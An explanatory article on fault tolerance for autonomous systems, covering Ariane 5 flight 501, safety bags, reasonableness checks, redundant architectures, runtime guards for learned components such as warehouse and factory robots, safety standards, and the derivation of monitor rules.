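# Fault tolerance for autonomous systems: safety bags, reasonableness checks, output interception and design diversity

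## Faults, errors and failures, and why learned components need guarding

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that tries to keep a system working, or at least harmless, after part of it goes wrong. The term entered the technical literature in 1967, after NASA had assigned the Jet Propulsion Laboratory to build unmanned spacecraft for interplanetary missions, some of which might last ten years or more. No technician could reach these spacecraft to repair them. Engineers later extended the idea from hardware to mistakes in software, and now apply it to autonomous systems such as driverless cars, drones, robots and programs that choose their own actions with little human supervision.

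Many autonomous systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a written specification. A learned component will sometimes be wrong in ways its developers cannot list in advance, so they add guards. A guard is any component or check that examines another part while the system runs. Some guards can only raise an alert, while others can intervene.

### What the three words mean

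Engineers in this field distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which are near-synonyms in everyday speech. Most of them follow the definitions that Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues published in 2004 in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event, observable by a user from outside, in which the service the system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a wrong piece of the system's internal state that may later lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a design mistake or a broken part. Faults can lie dormant for years until some input activates them. Many errors never lead to failures, because nothing uses the wrong value or because something catches it in time. Guards act after an error has occurred, to stop it from causing a failure.

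When one component fails, a component that depends on it receives a bad input, which acts as a fault there and produces a new error. This is called error propagation.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European launcher Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The inquiry board's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a single conversion of a number from one format to another.

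The launcher carried two inertial reference systems, each containing gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the vehicle's attitude and velocity. One was active and the other ran alongside it as a standby, with identical hardware and software. A separate main computer used their data to steer the engine nozzles.

The fault was in code that aligns the instruments while the launcher stands on the pad. This code served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but it kept running because the team had reused the software from Ariane 4. There, the extra running time let the crew resume after a late hold in the countdown without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. On Ariane 5 the reference systems switched to flight mode three seconds before engine ignition began, and the alignment function continued for another 50 seconds, until about 40 seconds into the flight. One of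 its results, the "horizontal bias", depends on horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value passed this limit and the conversion raised a software exception.

The specification required the reference system to respond to any exception by reporting a failure on the data bus, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did this first, and the active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. The active unit then sent a diagnostic bit pattern down the bus, which the main computer processed as flight data. The main computer calculated a large attitude deviation that had never occurred and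 swung the nozzles to their extreme positions to correct it. The launcher turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, the loads tore the boosters away from the main stage, and the self-destruct system fired as designed.

In the vocabulary above, the unprotected conversion was the fault. It was dormant on Ariane 4 because that rocket's trajectory kept the value in range. The overflow was the error, and the loss of attitude data was the reference system's failure. That failure was in turn a fault for the main computer, where the false deviation was the error and the nozzle movement was the failure.

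### Where the chain could have broken

The easiest place to add a guard was the conversion itself. Engineers had found seven variables in the code that could cause this kind of exception, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the processor's workload under a target of 80% and partly because they reasoned that these values were physically limited or had a wide margin. Lions found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to test that reasoning. A check that capped the horizontal bias at 32,767 would have been enough, and a wrong value would have done no harm because nothing in flight needed the number.

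The exception handler was a second chance to contain the error. The board wrote that the decision to shut down the processor "finally proved fatal". The reference system could have stopped only the alignment task and kept sending its best estimate of attitude. The European Space Agency accepted this after the inquiry. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) lists the corrections, which include switching the alignment function off after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

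Flight 501 also carried a standby unit running the same software. Duplicating a unit protects against random breakdowns. If each unit has, say, a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking down on a given flight, and the breakdowns are independent, both will break down on about one flight in a million. This calculation doesn't hold for a mistake in shared software, because any trajectory that triggers it in one unit triggers it in the other too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the usual remedy is design diversity, in which two teams build differently designed versions of the same thing. A diverse standby might well have kept working on flight 501, but this is not certain. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the specification, so a second team would have worked from the same incomplete document. Experiments have also found that separately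 written programs share mistakes more often than they would by chance.

The main computer could also have run a reasonableness check on the attitude data before using them. Such a check tests whether a value is possible or credible given physical limits, recent history or other sources. Suppose, for illustration, that the launcher cannot turn faster than 10 degrees a second. New data arrived every 72 milliseconds, so attitude could change by at most 0.72 degrees between readings, and a jump of 20 degrees would have to be wrong. Unlike the cap on the conversion, this check doesn't require anyone to have suspected the horizontal bias or to know why the data are bad. But by the time the main computer could have applied it, both reference systems had failed, and the board judged that this made the loss of the mission inevitable. A check that rejects the last available data needs a simpler controller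 or procedure to fall back on, and Ariane 5 had none for this case.

A safety bag on the nozzle commands would have had the same problem. A safety bag is an independent monitor, built to its own safety specification, that can block or override the main system. The monitor would have needed its own source of attitude data to recognise that the fatal command was wrong, and after blocking it would have had to decide what to do with a launcher in mid-air. A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A train can reach one by stopping on the track, but a rocket thirty seconds into its flight has no comparable state.

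### Avoiding, tolerating and managing

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, last revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby classify the possible defences using a model with four system states: OK, error, safe failure and unsafe failure. Fault avoidance is meant to keep the system from moving from OK to error, through rigorous development. Fault tolerance is meant to return the system from error to OK before anyone outside notices. If fault tolerance is missing or has not worked, failure management is meant to bring the system to a safe failure from which it can recover. For example, a train halts and the operator takes it out of service. They also include resilience, which is recovery from an unsafe failure, as when a railway revises its signalling after a crash.

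Flight 501 illustrates all of these. Switching off the alignment code after lift-off would have been avoidance, and continuing to send best-effort data would have been tolerance. The self-destruct system was failure management, and it worked. The programme used tolerance against random hardware breakdowns but relied on avoidance for software, which it presumed correct until shown otherwise. That avoidance was incomplete, because engineers replaced the two reference systems with software stand-ins in the full flight simulations, for reasons the inquiry board called technically valid, and no equipment test used the Ariane 5 trajectory. The board wanted engineers to treat software as faulty until the best current methods demonstrate that it is correct.

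For systems with learned components, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that avoidance cannot be the main strategy. It requires a thorough understanding of how a component works, which nobody has for a large neural network, and testing alone cannot compensate for that gap where failures must be very rare. They describe proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative. Their position is contested. Many researchers work on making the learned component itself trustworthy through careful training, analysis and testing, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that real systems will mix avoidance and tolerance. They prefer tolerance wherever someone can write down clear safety requirements. They reserve failure management and resilience for settings where society can accept some failures and learn from them, which excludes settings where the harm would be irreversible.

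### Where the techniques came from

The main techniques of software fault tolerance are older than the learned components they now surround, and two of them use more than one version of a program. In a recovery block, the program runs a primary version and checks the result with an acceptance test; if the result fails, the program restores its earlier state and tries an alternate version. Randell and Xu (2025), in *Looking Back on Recovery Blocks and Conversations*, date the idea to a 1975 paper from Brian Randell's group at Newcastle. In N-version programming, separate teams write several versions from one specification, and the system runs them all and compares the outputs, often by majority vote. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis introduced this method in 1977, in the hope that teams working apart would seldom make the same mistake.

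The other techniques need no second version of the whole program. An early and much-cited safety bag guarded Elektra, an Austrian railway interlocking system of the late 1980s. It checked the main program's commands against a separate set of safety rules before they could reach the points and signals. Reasonableness checks are an old programming practice rather than one person's invention. Lecture slides from Purdue University list them with overflow detection and watchdog timers as ways to contain a fault in one module. Torres-Pomales (2000), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, a tutorial for NASA, similarly recommends that every module validate its data so that bad values do not spread. Output interception means holding an output until it has been checked, then passing, changing, replacing or rejecting it. It grew out of similar advice on confining faults, such as asking for a second confirmation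 before carrying out an action.

These methods differ in how much their designer must know about correct answers. Avižienis points out that an acceptance test must be specific to each service, whereas a vote can use one generic procedure for all of them. Voting needs no definition of the correct answer because it relies on disagreement among the versions to reveal mistakes, so it misses any mistake that most of them share.

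### Why learned components strain these methods

*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of guards for perception, begins with the lack of a specification. The Ariane engineers could at least go through their code and list seven risky variables. Nobody can make such a list for a neural network, because it has millions or billions of numerical weights, set by training, and no requirement corresponds to any of them. Developers cannot write the requirement down either, since they train a network to find pedestrians precisely because nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels. They use examples instead of a definition, and the examples always leave something out. The survey describes a network that learned to label street scenes from a dataset with a fixed set of categories that did not include "dog". When a dog crosses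 the road, every label the network can give it is wrong.

A network's internals are also opaque. An investigator can trace an overflow to a line of code, as the board did, and confirm the repair by rerunning the flight in simulation. But it is hard to say why a network produced a particular answer from a particular image, and so hard to know how many other images would do the same. Checking every image is impossible because even a modest operational design domain (the roads, weather and speeds a system is meant for) contains far too many possible camera images.

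The third problem is that a network's confidence scores are an unreliable guard. Classifiers usually attach a score to each answer, but networks can give wrong answers with high scores, and a guard that discards anything below, say, 0.9 would let these through. Ferreira and colleagues therefore conclude that designers cannot use the raw scores to detect failures. The error in the older software on flight 501 was easier to detect because the overflow raised an exception, although the system responded to it wrongly. A network that labels a pedestrian as a patch of road raises no exception, and its output has the same form as a correct one.

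Developers often retrain learned components and release new versions, and retraining can change behaviour in ways nobody intended. Rocket builders mostly avoid this difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby note that any argument from past operation assumes that the future will resemble the past, and they count software updates among the things that can break this assumption. A million kilometres driven safely with one version of a network are therefore weaker evidence about the next version. A guard tuned to the old version's typical mistakes may also work poorly with the new one.

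The main difficulty is that a guard needs a definition of "wrong" that does not depend on the component it guards. Sometimes this is easy to find. For a factory robot that must not hit people, Ferreira and colleagues give the rule that the braking distance must stay below the distance to the nearest obstacle, as measured by a laser. At 1.2 metres per second, with brakes that slow the robot by 0.8 metres per second every second, the braking distance is 0.9 metres. The guard can compare this with the laser measurement without any information about the robot's learned parts. A definition is harder to find for a car's emergency braking system, which should stop for a pedestrian but only slow down a little for a moving vehicle, because the laser cannot tell the two apart. If the guard brakes hard for both, the car becomes almost unusable. If it relies on the car's own neural network to distinguish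 them, it will miss the pedestrian whenever the network does.

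## Choosing what to guard and where to place the guard

To design a guard, engineers first list the hazards the system could create. They then work out which outputs could cause each one, whether the system has a safe state, and how quickly it can get there. The answers narrow the choice of architecture, meaning which components the system has and which of them can overrule the others.

A warehouse robot, for example, might carry tall shelving units through aisles where people also work. Its top speed is 2 metres per second. A learned planner reads the cameras, a map and the list of orders, and sends a speed and a steering angle to the wheels ten times a second. It also decides when to raise or lower the shelves, which job to do next and what arrival time to report. An older, hand-written planner can do the same work more slowly.

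### From hazards to outputs

A hazard is a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of harm. The robot might hit someone, tip its shelves over, lower them onto a foot or block a fire exit. To find less obvious hazards, engineers often use HAZOP, in which they ask what would happen if each output were late, wrong or absent. A wrong speed command could drive the robot into a person. A braking command that arrives half a second late lets the robot travel another metre at full speed. If no command arrives, the result depends on whether the wheels hold their last speed or stop, and the team should settle that before designing any guard. Bloomfield and Rushby expect HAZOP to need extra prompts for AI systems, such as "is a lie" or "is biased".

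The same exercise shows which outputs need no safety guard, such as an arrival time, where an error is only a nuisance. *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) sorts the functions of a modern car this way. Adaptive cruise control does not have to be safe on its own, because a separate collision-avoidance function deals with the danger. The paper treats lane assist and collision avoidance as the true safety functions and argues that conventional technology could provide both. Lane assist could use a cable under the road, and collision avoidance could apply simple rules to laser or radar measurements. Every road is unlikely to get a cable, so the example works better for collision avoidance.

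Sometimes changing where or how the system operates removes the hazard, so no guard is needed. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus that runs on its own isolated track and so doesn't need sophisticated perception. The warehouse could likewise fence people out of the robot's aisles, if people and robots don't need to work side by side.

A guard can also create hazards. Suppose the shelving unit is 0.8 metres wide and deep, with its centre of mass 1.2 metres above the floor. It starts to tip when the robot accelerates, brakes or turns at more than about 3.3 metres per second squared (9.8 × 0.4 / 1.2). A guard that brakes as hard as the wheels allow could avoid hitting a pedestrian but tip the shelves onto someone else. The designers therefore limit braking to 1 metre per second squared and accept a longer stopping distance.

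### The safe state and the time needed to reach it

The robot's obvious safe state is standing still with its shelves lowered. If a guard takes 0.2 seconds to react, a robot at full speed travels 0.4 metres before the brakes act and another 2 metres while braking. In total, it takes 2.4 metres and 2.2 seconds to stop.

Suppose someone steps out from between two racks, 1.5 metres ahead. No guard can prevent this collision at full speed, however quickly it recognises the person. The robot has to drive more slowly wherever people can appear at that distance. At 1.5 metres per second, it stops in just over 1.4 metres. Calculations like this belong early in the design, before anyone chooses a guard, because they can show that the system needs a different speed limit.

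Stopping is not always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby cite dozens of incidents, reported by the City of San Francisco, in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders. A robot that stops in front of a fire exit could kill people during a fire, so someone must be able to move it. The robot can usually be allowed to stop after a fault, but an aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state in seconds, so it needs an architecture that keeps working.

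### Four architectures

The simplest architecture is a single channel with checks, where one computer runs the planner and tests its outputs. A command-and-monitor pair has two computers that calculate the same command. One drives the wheels, and the other disconnects it if their commands differ by too much. With a safety bag, only the main controller does the full job, so the second computer can be much simpler. With three voting channels, all three do the full job, and a voter passes on the command that at least two share.

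| Architecture | What it detects | After a fault | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single channel with checks | Crashes, missed deadlines and impossible values. Misses a plausible but wrong command. | Usually stops, or restarts and tries again | Lowest: extra code on the same computer |
| Command-and-monitor pair | Disagreement between the channels. Misses any mistake that both make. | Stops, unless a second pair takes over | Two full computers and a comparator, plus a second version of the software to reveal design mistakes |
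| Main controller with a safety bag | Commands or states that break a safety rule, whatever the cause. Misses hazards for which nobody wrote a rule. | Continues if there is a fallback, otherwise stops | A small extra computer, often separate sensors, the work of writing and verifying the rules, and false alarms |
| Three voting channels | One channel that disagrees with the others. Misses mistakes that two or more make together. | Continues on the channels that agree | Three full computers and a voter, plus extra versions of the software to reveal design mistakes |

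For the warehouse robot, the main worry is that the planner will send a bad command even when it is working as built. Three identical planners would all send the same bad command, just as Ariane 5's two inertial reference systems failed together. Three different planners would cost far more and might still share mistakes. Since the robot can usually stop safely, a safety bag is a more direct and cheaper safeguard.

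The designers must then decide where the safety bag gets its information. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "local model" for an autonomous system's running picture of its surroundings, including the position of each nearby object. A safety bag that reads the planner's local model misses whatever the planner has missed, so they classify it as impossible to assure, even if engineers have verified every line of its code. They contrast it with a guard that keeps a drone inside permitted airspace using only data from a conventional navigation system. The robot can have a similar guard if a laser scanner wired directly to the safety bag measures the distance to the nearest object without any learned software.

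A guard this simple tends to intervene often and abruptly. Nuclear power stations reduce this problem by using three layers of systems. A control system runs the plant efficiently, a limitation system nudges it back when it drifts towards the edge of its safe range, and a shutdown system acts only when safety parameters have crossed their limits. The shutdown system provides the safety guarantee, and the limitation system reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

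Winther and Fredriksen apply this idea to existing machines that already have an independent safety function. They keep the old controller and add the AI beside it. In every cycle, a safety bag, which they call a monitor, decides which of the two will control the next cycle. Suppose a robot's laser scanner forces an emergency stop once a week under the old controller and twenty times a week under the AI. A safety bag that hands control to the old controller shortly before the robot reaches the scanner's limit could prevent most of the extra stops. Here the safety bag protects reliability. If it fails, the scanner still protects people, provided that nothing in the upgrade can interfere with the scanner.

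Without an independent scanner, the safety bag and the old planner must keep the robot safe by themselves. Winther and Fredriksen list three claims that engineers must then support. The safety bag must detect in time that the robot is leaving its permitted range, and transfer control. The old planner must be able to avoid an unsafe state from wherever it takes over, which could be in a tight turn at full speed. The learned planner and the safety bag must both be unable to make the old planner fail, for instance by using up a shared processor. Winther and Fredriksen consider this arrangement viable in many situations, but only if the machine changes state slowly enough for the handover to finish in time.

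Layers also have to be compatible. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car whose main system recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but whose emergency guard detects an unclassified obstruction and brakes hard. An intermediate safety system could have changed lanes earlier as a precaution. They also suggest using several simple guards, each for one set of conditions, and a detector to choose between them. The robot might have one guard for wide transport aisles and a stricter one for the packing area. The detector then becomes a safety component too, because applying the wide-aisle rules in the packing area would be dangerous.

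### Checking the command or checking the robot

A safety bag can test each command before it reaches the wheels, or let commands through and watch what the robot does. Winther and Fredriksen argue that many systems change state slowly enough for the second method to work, and that it gives the AI the most freedom because the guard intervenes at the last possible moment.

Suppose the robot is moving at 1 metre per second, someone is standing 2 metres ahead, and the planner commands 2 metres per second. An output check tests the commanded speed and rejects it, because the robot would need 2.4 metres to stop. A state check tests the actual speed. If the robot can gain at most 1 metre per second every second, it could still stop within 0.94 metres after accelerating for another 0.2 seconds, so the check allows the command. If the planner kept commanding 2 metres per second, the state check would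 have to intervene after just under 0.4 seconds. By then the planner would have had three chances to revise its command. The plan may have been to speed up briefly and then turn into a side aisle, a good manoeuvre that the output check would have forbidden.

To prevent tipping, however, the guard should check the planner's command before it takes effect. If the planner orders a turn with a radius of 1 metre at full speed, the sideways acceleration is 4 metres per second squared, above the 3.3 at which the shelves tip. By the time a tilt sensor detects the problem, the shelves may already be falling, and braking could make the fall worse. Checking the command is easy because it requires only the speed, the steering angle and the dimensions of the load.

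The robot therefore needs a state check for collisions and an output check for tipping. The output check limits the planner's skill to what the guard's rules allow. Winther and Fredriksen point out that such a check discards any output that breaks its rules, even one better than anything a conventional algorithm would produce. A state check restricts the planner much less, but it needs accurate measurements and a reliable estimate of how quickly things can get worse. If a worker has loaded the robot so heavily that it brakes at half the expected rate, the guard will act too late to prevent a collision.

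### Where trust should rest

So far the learned planner has not had to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer tolerating faults in learned components to avoiding them, call this the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, bases the safety argument on the learned component itself. They describe a spectrum between the two, depending on how much the safety argument relies on the quality of the learned component.

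The best argument for relying on guards is that engineers can understand them. A program that compares a laser distance with a stopping distance may be short enough for several people to read in full. Engineers would have to rely mainly on testing to assess the planner, and testing is slow. Bloomfield and Rushby use the rule that if all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failure, it has about a 50% chance of running that long again without failure. A fleet of 100 robots working around the clock would take nearly fourteen months to collect a million hours, and a perfect record would still give only about a 50% chance of a failure-free second million. A guard that treats the planner as a black box avoids this difficulty, and Winther and Fredriksen note that the AI could then keep learning in service.

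In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) more bluntly call the alignment of opaque AI models an intractable problem and want engineers to turn to the safe use of AI instead. But they accept that when AI provides most of a system's functions, the external checks will probably need AI too. This matters because the case for guards is strongest when the guard is simple.

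The case for working on the component starts from the weaknesses of simple guards. Bloomfield and Rushby report American Automobile Association tests of automatic emergency braking, the obvious guard for a self-driving car, in which current systems had some effect against rear-end collisions and none against sideways collisions at intersections. They also cite a study that used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents involving human drivers. A guard that covers one or two categories leaves the rest to the main system, which must therefore be reliable. More sophisticated perception could also detect danger earlier and allow a gentler response. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a counterargument, which is that however many ways there are to get into trouble, there are few last-second responses, essentially braking or swerving, though this helps only if the guard can choose the right one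 every time.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the fullest programme for assuring the component itself. The March 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning adds "learning assurance" to the existing methods for aircraft software. Developers have to show that their data are correct, complete and representative, and that the trained model performs adequately on data it has not seen and is robust in all foreseeable conditions. EASA does not claim that this will always be enough, and a separate part of its framework deals with the risk that remains when people cannot examine the model's inner workings well enough.

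Guards that need perception fall between the two positions. The robot's laser scanner might sit 20 centimetres above the floor, where it detects ankles and rack legs. It will miss the waist-high forks of a parked lift truck, or a worker leaning out from a ladder. To recognise these, the guard needs cameras and probably a neural network. The guard's distance comparison is still simple and can be verified, but its result now depends on a learned component, so the engineers need the kind of evidence about data and training that EASA describes.

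Separate perception software for the guard would help, and it can have an easier task than the planner's. The planner has to distinguish a person from a trolley to predict how the object will move, but the guard may only need to detect that something is there. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, after its sensors had detected her for more than five seconds. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and so never worked out her path. A guard that ignored categories might have braked for her, though it might also have braked for many harmless objects. Bloomfield and Rushby find it plausible that a simpler model is more trustworthy, but say this would be hard to demonstrate. They therefore prefer to keep a conventional guard as the last layer and use a learned guard to reduce how often the conventional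 one has to act.

Settling the question hazard by hazard makes more sense than settling it once for the whole robot. The laser scanner is sufficient for collisions at floor level, so proving the planner safe would add little. No equally simple guard exists for overhanging forks, so the safety case has to rely partly on a neural network. The warehouse could also remove this hazard by banning lift trucks from the aisles.

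### What standards and regulators require

IEC 61508 is the general standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, and ISO 26262 is its adaptation for cars. Under both, developers identify hazards, derive safety requirements from them, and work more rigorously where the risk is greater. IEC 61508 grades safety functions from SIL 1 to SIL 4, while ISO 26262 has levels from ASIL A to ASIL D. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

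These standards suit a hand-written guard much better than a neural network. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, assessed the software methods in ISO 26262, weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods remained usable, even if engineers could interpret the code. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, 97% of the testing methods remained usable, but only 26% of the verification methods did. A short program that compares two distances has both a specification and readable code, so neither limitation applies to it.

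ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, in December 2024 to fill some of this gap. It supplements ISO 26262. For other industries, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), or TR 5469, covers three uses of AI: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards equipment under AI control, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The warehouse robot with its laser scanner is an example of the second. TR 5469 is a technical report that describes methods but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's project entry for Part 1 of that series, keeps the same three uses. The series was still in committee in 2026. The comment period for the draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems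 — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

Aviation has gone furthest in writing guards into a standard. ASTM F3269, first published in 2017 for unmanned aircraft, describes an architecture in which run-time checks bound the behaviour of a complex function. Winther and Fredriksen describe the 2021 version as an alternative to proving the function safe at design time. A drone maker can therefore base its safety case on the checks and the fallback, without having to prove that the learned planner is safe.

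EASA puts more weight on the component, but limits where it will accept one. Its March 2024 guidance initially excludes machine-learning items at the two most demanding assurance levels, because experience is limited and some ways of showing compliance do not yet exist. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, as a robot's planner might. EASA (2026) added reinforcement learning in Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, along with systems that act without a human present, and took comments until 12 August 2026.

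None of this is binding law yet. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, and a second proposal is to connect them to the existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) also applied the idea behind guards to AI tools used by approved aviation organisations. It suggested that these tools may need no qualification of their own if someone verifies their outputs fully and independently. If people rely on an output without such a check, the tool would need to be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

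## Writing the rules of a safety bag

If a drone maker bases its safety case on run-time checks, as ASTM F3269 allows, a mistake in the rules for those checks is also a mistake in the safety case. The rules matter most in a safety bag, because it can overrule everything else on board.

A safety bag is a guard with its own hardware, its own specification and the authority to act, so a crash or an overloaded processor in the main system does not disable it. The specification lists what must never happen and leaves out how to do the job, so its writers don't need to know how the main program works. Winther and Fredriksen point out that a guard that treats the AI as a black box has to work from a model of the controlled system. Its rules therefore come from the physics of the machine and the hazards around it.

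Many published guards have only some of these features. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019), a doctoral thesis from LAAS-CNRS, describes a 2012 monitor that could filter commands and stop its robot. But it got its information about the surroundings from the robot's own controller, so it could share the controller's errors. Another monitor ran on separate hardware in a robot that guided visitors for five months. It could observe and do little, but faults in the main software could not affect it.

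### Elektra

Elektra is an Austrian railway interlocking, a system that controls the points and signals of a station so that no two trains receive conflicting routes. Alcatel Austria began developing it in 1985 and put the first one into operation in 1989, according to *The ELEKTRA railway signalling system* (Kantz and Koza, 1995). Elektra has two channels of different design, one to compute the commands and one to check them against the safety rules. Its computers are also triplicated to keep the railway running when one breaks down.

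*Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems* (Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher, 1987) describes a prototype of the checking channel written as a production system, a program made up of if-then rules that take effect whenever their conditions match the current facts. Production systems counted as AI at the time, so the AI in Elektra was in the checking channel. The prototype was to contain roughly 100 to 200 safety rules. A typical interlocking rule would forbid the points to move while a train is standing on them.

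A couple of hundred rules can be enough for a station because the facts they depend on are few and clear. A stretch of track is occupied or free, and a set of points is set one way or the other. Railways had also worked out which combinations to forbid long before they had computers, so the rule writers did not have to start from the main program. If the checking channel refuses a command, the signal can safely stay at red. Designers of mobile robots have these advantages to a lesser degree, if at all.

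By 1995 about 15 Elektra systems were running. In January 2002 Alcatel delivered one with 188 sets of points to the marshalling yard at Wels and called it the largest electronic interlocking in operation in Austria (Progressive Railroading, *Austrian Railways selects Alcatel for electronic interlocking system*, 2002). Thales later listed Elektra among its products, still with two different software channels and approval at SIL 4, the highest safety level. These are good signs that railways trusted the design, but installation counts don't show how often the second channel blocked dangerous or harmless commands.

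### From a hazard to a rule

To derive a rule, engineers take a hazard from the hazard analysis, write a safety goal in words, and turn the goal into a condition on quantities the guard can measure. They then add a margin, so that the guard acts before anyone is in danger, and choose what it may do when the margin is reached.

Suppose a mobile robot carries parts between the buildings of a factory at up to 10 metres per second. The hazard is that it hits someone, which must never happen. As with the warehouse robot, the engineers turn this goal into a condition on a laser's readings: the distance to the nearest object must always exceed the robot's stopping distance. A wheel sensor supplies the speed.

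If the robot moves at speed v, takes a time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a, it needs

v·t + v²/(2a)

to stop. The first part is the distance it covers before the brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 5 metres per second squared, a robot at full speed travels 5 metres and then another 10, which makes 15 metres.

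A guard that triggered only at a reading of 15 metres would sometimes act too late. If the laser can overestimate a distance by 1 metre, the object may be only 14 metres away, so the engineers add a metre. They add another because the guard checks only every 0.1 seconds, and at its full speed of 10 metres per second the robot covers a metre between checks. The threshold at that speed is therefore 17 metres. Recalculating the threshold for the current speed is better than always using 17 metres, because at 5 metres per second it falls to 6.5 metres, which lets a slow robot work much closer to walls and machines.

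This rule depends on the braking figure, which the guard doesn't measure. On a wet floor the robot might brake at only 3 metres per second squared. It would then need 5 + 16.7 = 21.7 metres to stop, or 23.7 with the two allowances. If the guard still acts at 17 metres, and the laser error and the wait for the next check use up 2 of them, the robot hits the object at about 6.3 metres per second (23 kilometres an hour), even though the guard's program runs exactly as specified. With a perfect laser and an immediate check, it would still hit at 5.3 metres per second.

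The engineers could assume a wet floor all the time and accept the longer threshold. They could also limit the robot to 8 metres per second in the wet, for which 17 metres is just enough, but someone or something has to detect that the floor is wet. Masson cites a guard that also adjusts its margins and can increase the safety distance when a distance sensor becomes faulty.

The 17-metre threshold is also calculated for an object that stays still. Sterela, a French company whose robot inspects airport runway lights, allowed for pedestrians moving at 5 kilometres an hour when it calculated its own threshold. The factory robot needs up to 2.6 seconds to stop on a dry floor, including the wait for the next check. Someone walking towards it at 5 kilometres an hour covers 3.6 metres in that time, so the threshold rises to nearly 21 metres.

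Braking is not always the right intervention here. Masson cites a 2010 analysis of accidents between people and robots, which found that most came from crushing a person against an object. A robot that shuts down in that position keeps the person trapped. The fallback determines what should happen instead of a stop, or after one.

### When the goal has no measurement

The middle step can take a lot of judgement. Sterela's robot, for example, drives along runways at night at up to 1.4 metres per second, holding a light sensor 15 to 20 centimetres above each lamp. Masson and colleagues applied HAZOP to its planned missions and listed 1,623 possible deviations. They judged only 97 to be both meaningful and harmful, and reduced these to ten serious hazards.

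The guard could address only four of the ten hazards, so a safety bag cannot be assumed to cover the whole hazard list. Operating rules covered five of the others, such as the robot starting work on a runway that is open to aircraft, and the mechanical design covered the last.

One of the four was that the robot might block a runway when an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. The first idea, having the robot drive itself off, would have required trustworthy navigation, motors, sensors and battery readings, so the guard would have depended on almost everything it was meant not to rely on. Masson proposes that the operator fetch the robot instead. The operator cannot see it in the dark, so it sends its position by radio. Assuming that the position data are reliable, only a lost connection could leave the operator searching. The resulting rule is that the robot must not move without a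 working connection, and the guard stops it as soon as the connection drops.

Each step is reasonable, but together they replace "the runway can always be cleared" with "the robot stands still when the radio fails". The two are equivalent only if the operator can reach the robot in time. Masson says that this kind of translation relies on the engineer's expertise and that no method for it exists yet.

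### Searching for rules automatically

Once engineers have a measurable condition, they must still decide which intervention to use in each situation. This is simple with one threshold and one brake, but difficult when several quantities interact. SMOF, the Safety Monitoring Framework from LAAS-CNRS (Machin, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018), automates this choice by searching for combinations of interventions that keep the system safe while leaving it able to work.

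SMOF divides each measured quantity into a few bands and treats every combination of bands as a state. A catastrophic state is one that breaks the safety condition, which SMOF treats as irreversible. A warning state is one from which the system could reach a catastrophic state in a single step, so the guard has to act there. For each intervention, the engineer specifies which changes it prevents and when it works. For example, braking may keep the speed from rising above a limit only if the guard brakes as soon as the speed enters the band below that limit.

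The tool then assigns interventions to warning states, abandoning unpromising combinations early. A model checker, a program that examines every possible path through the states, tests the results against two requirements. The first, safety, is that no path leads to a catastrophic state. The second, permissiveness, is by default that every non-catastrophic state remains reachable from every other. Without permissiveness, the tool could meet the safety requirement by keeping the brakes on permanently.

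The main case study was a Kuka factory robot that works alongside people and has an arm on a moving platform. The hazard analysis produced 13 safety conditions, and the guard could handle seven of them. One condition was that the arm must not be extended while the platform is moving above a certain speed. Three speed bands and two arm positions give six states.

With only the brakes available, SMOF found no acceptable rules. The guard could keep the robot safe only by braking whenever the robot approached the speed limit, even with the arm folded, so the robot could never travel fast. If the guard allowed a higher speed with the arm folded, the arm might then extend, and braking would be too late. After the engineers added a second intervention, a lock that prevents a folded arm from extending, SMOF found exactly one solution.

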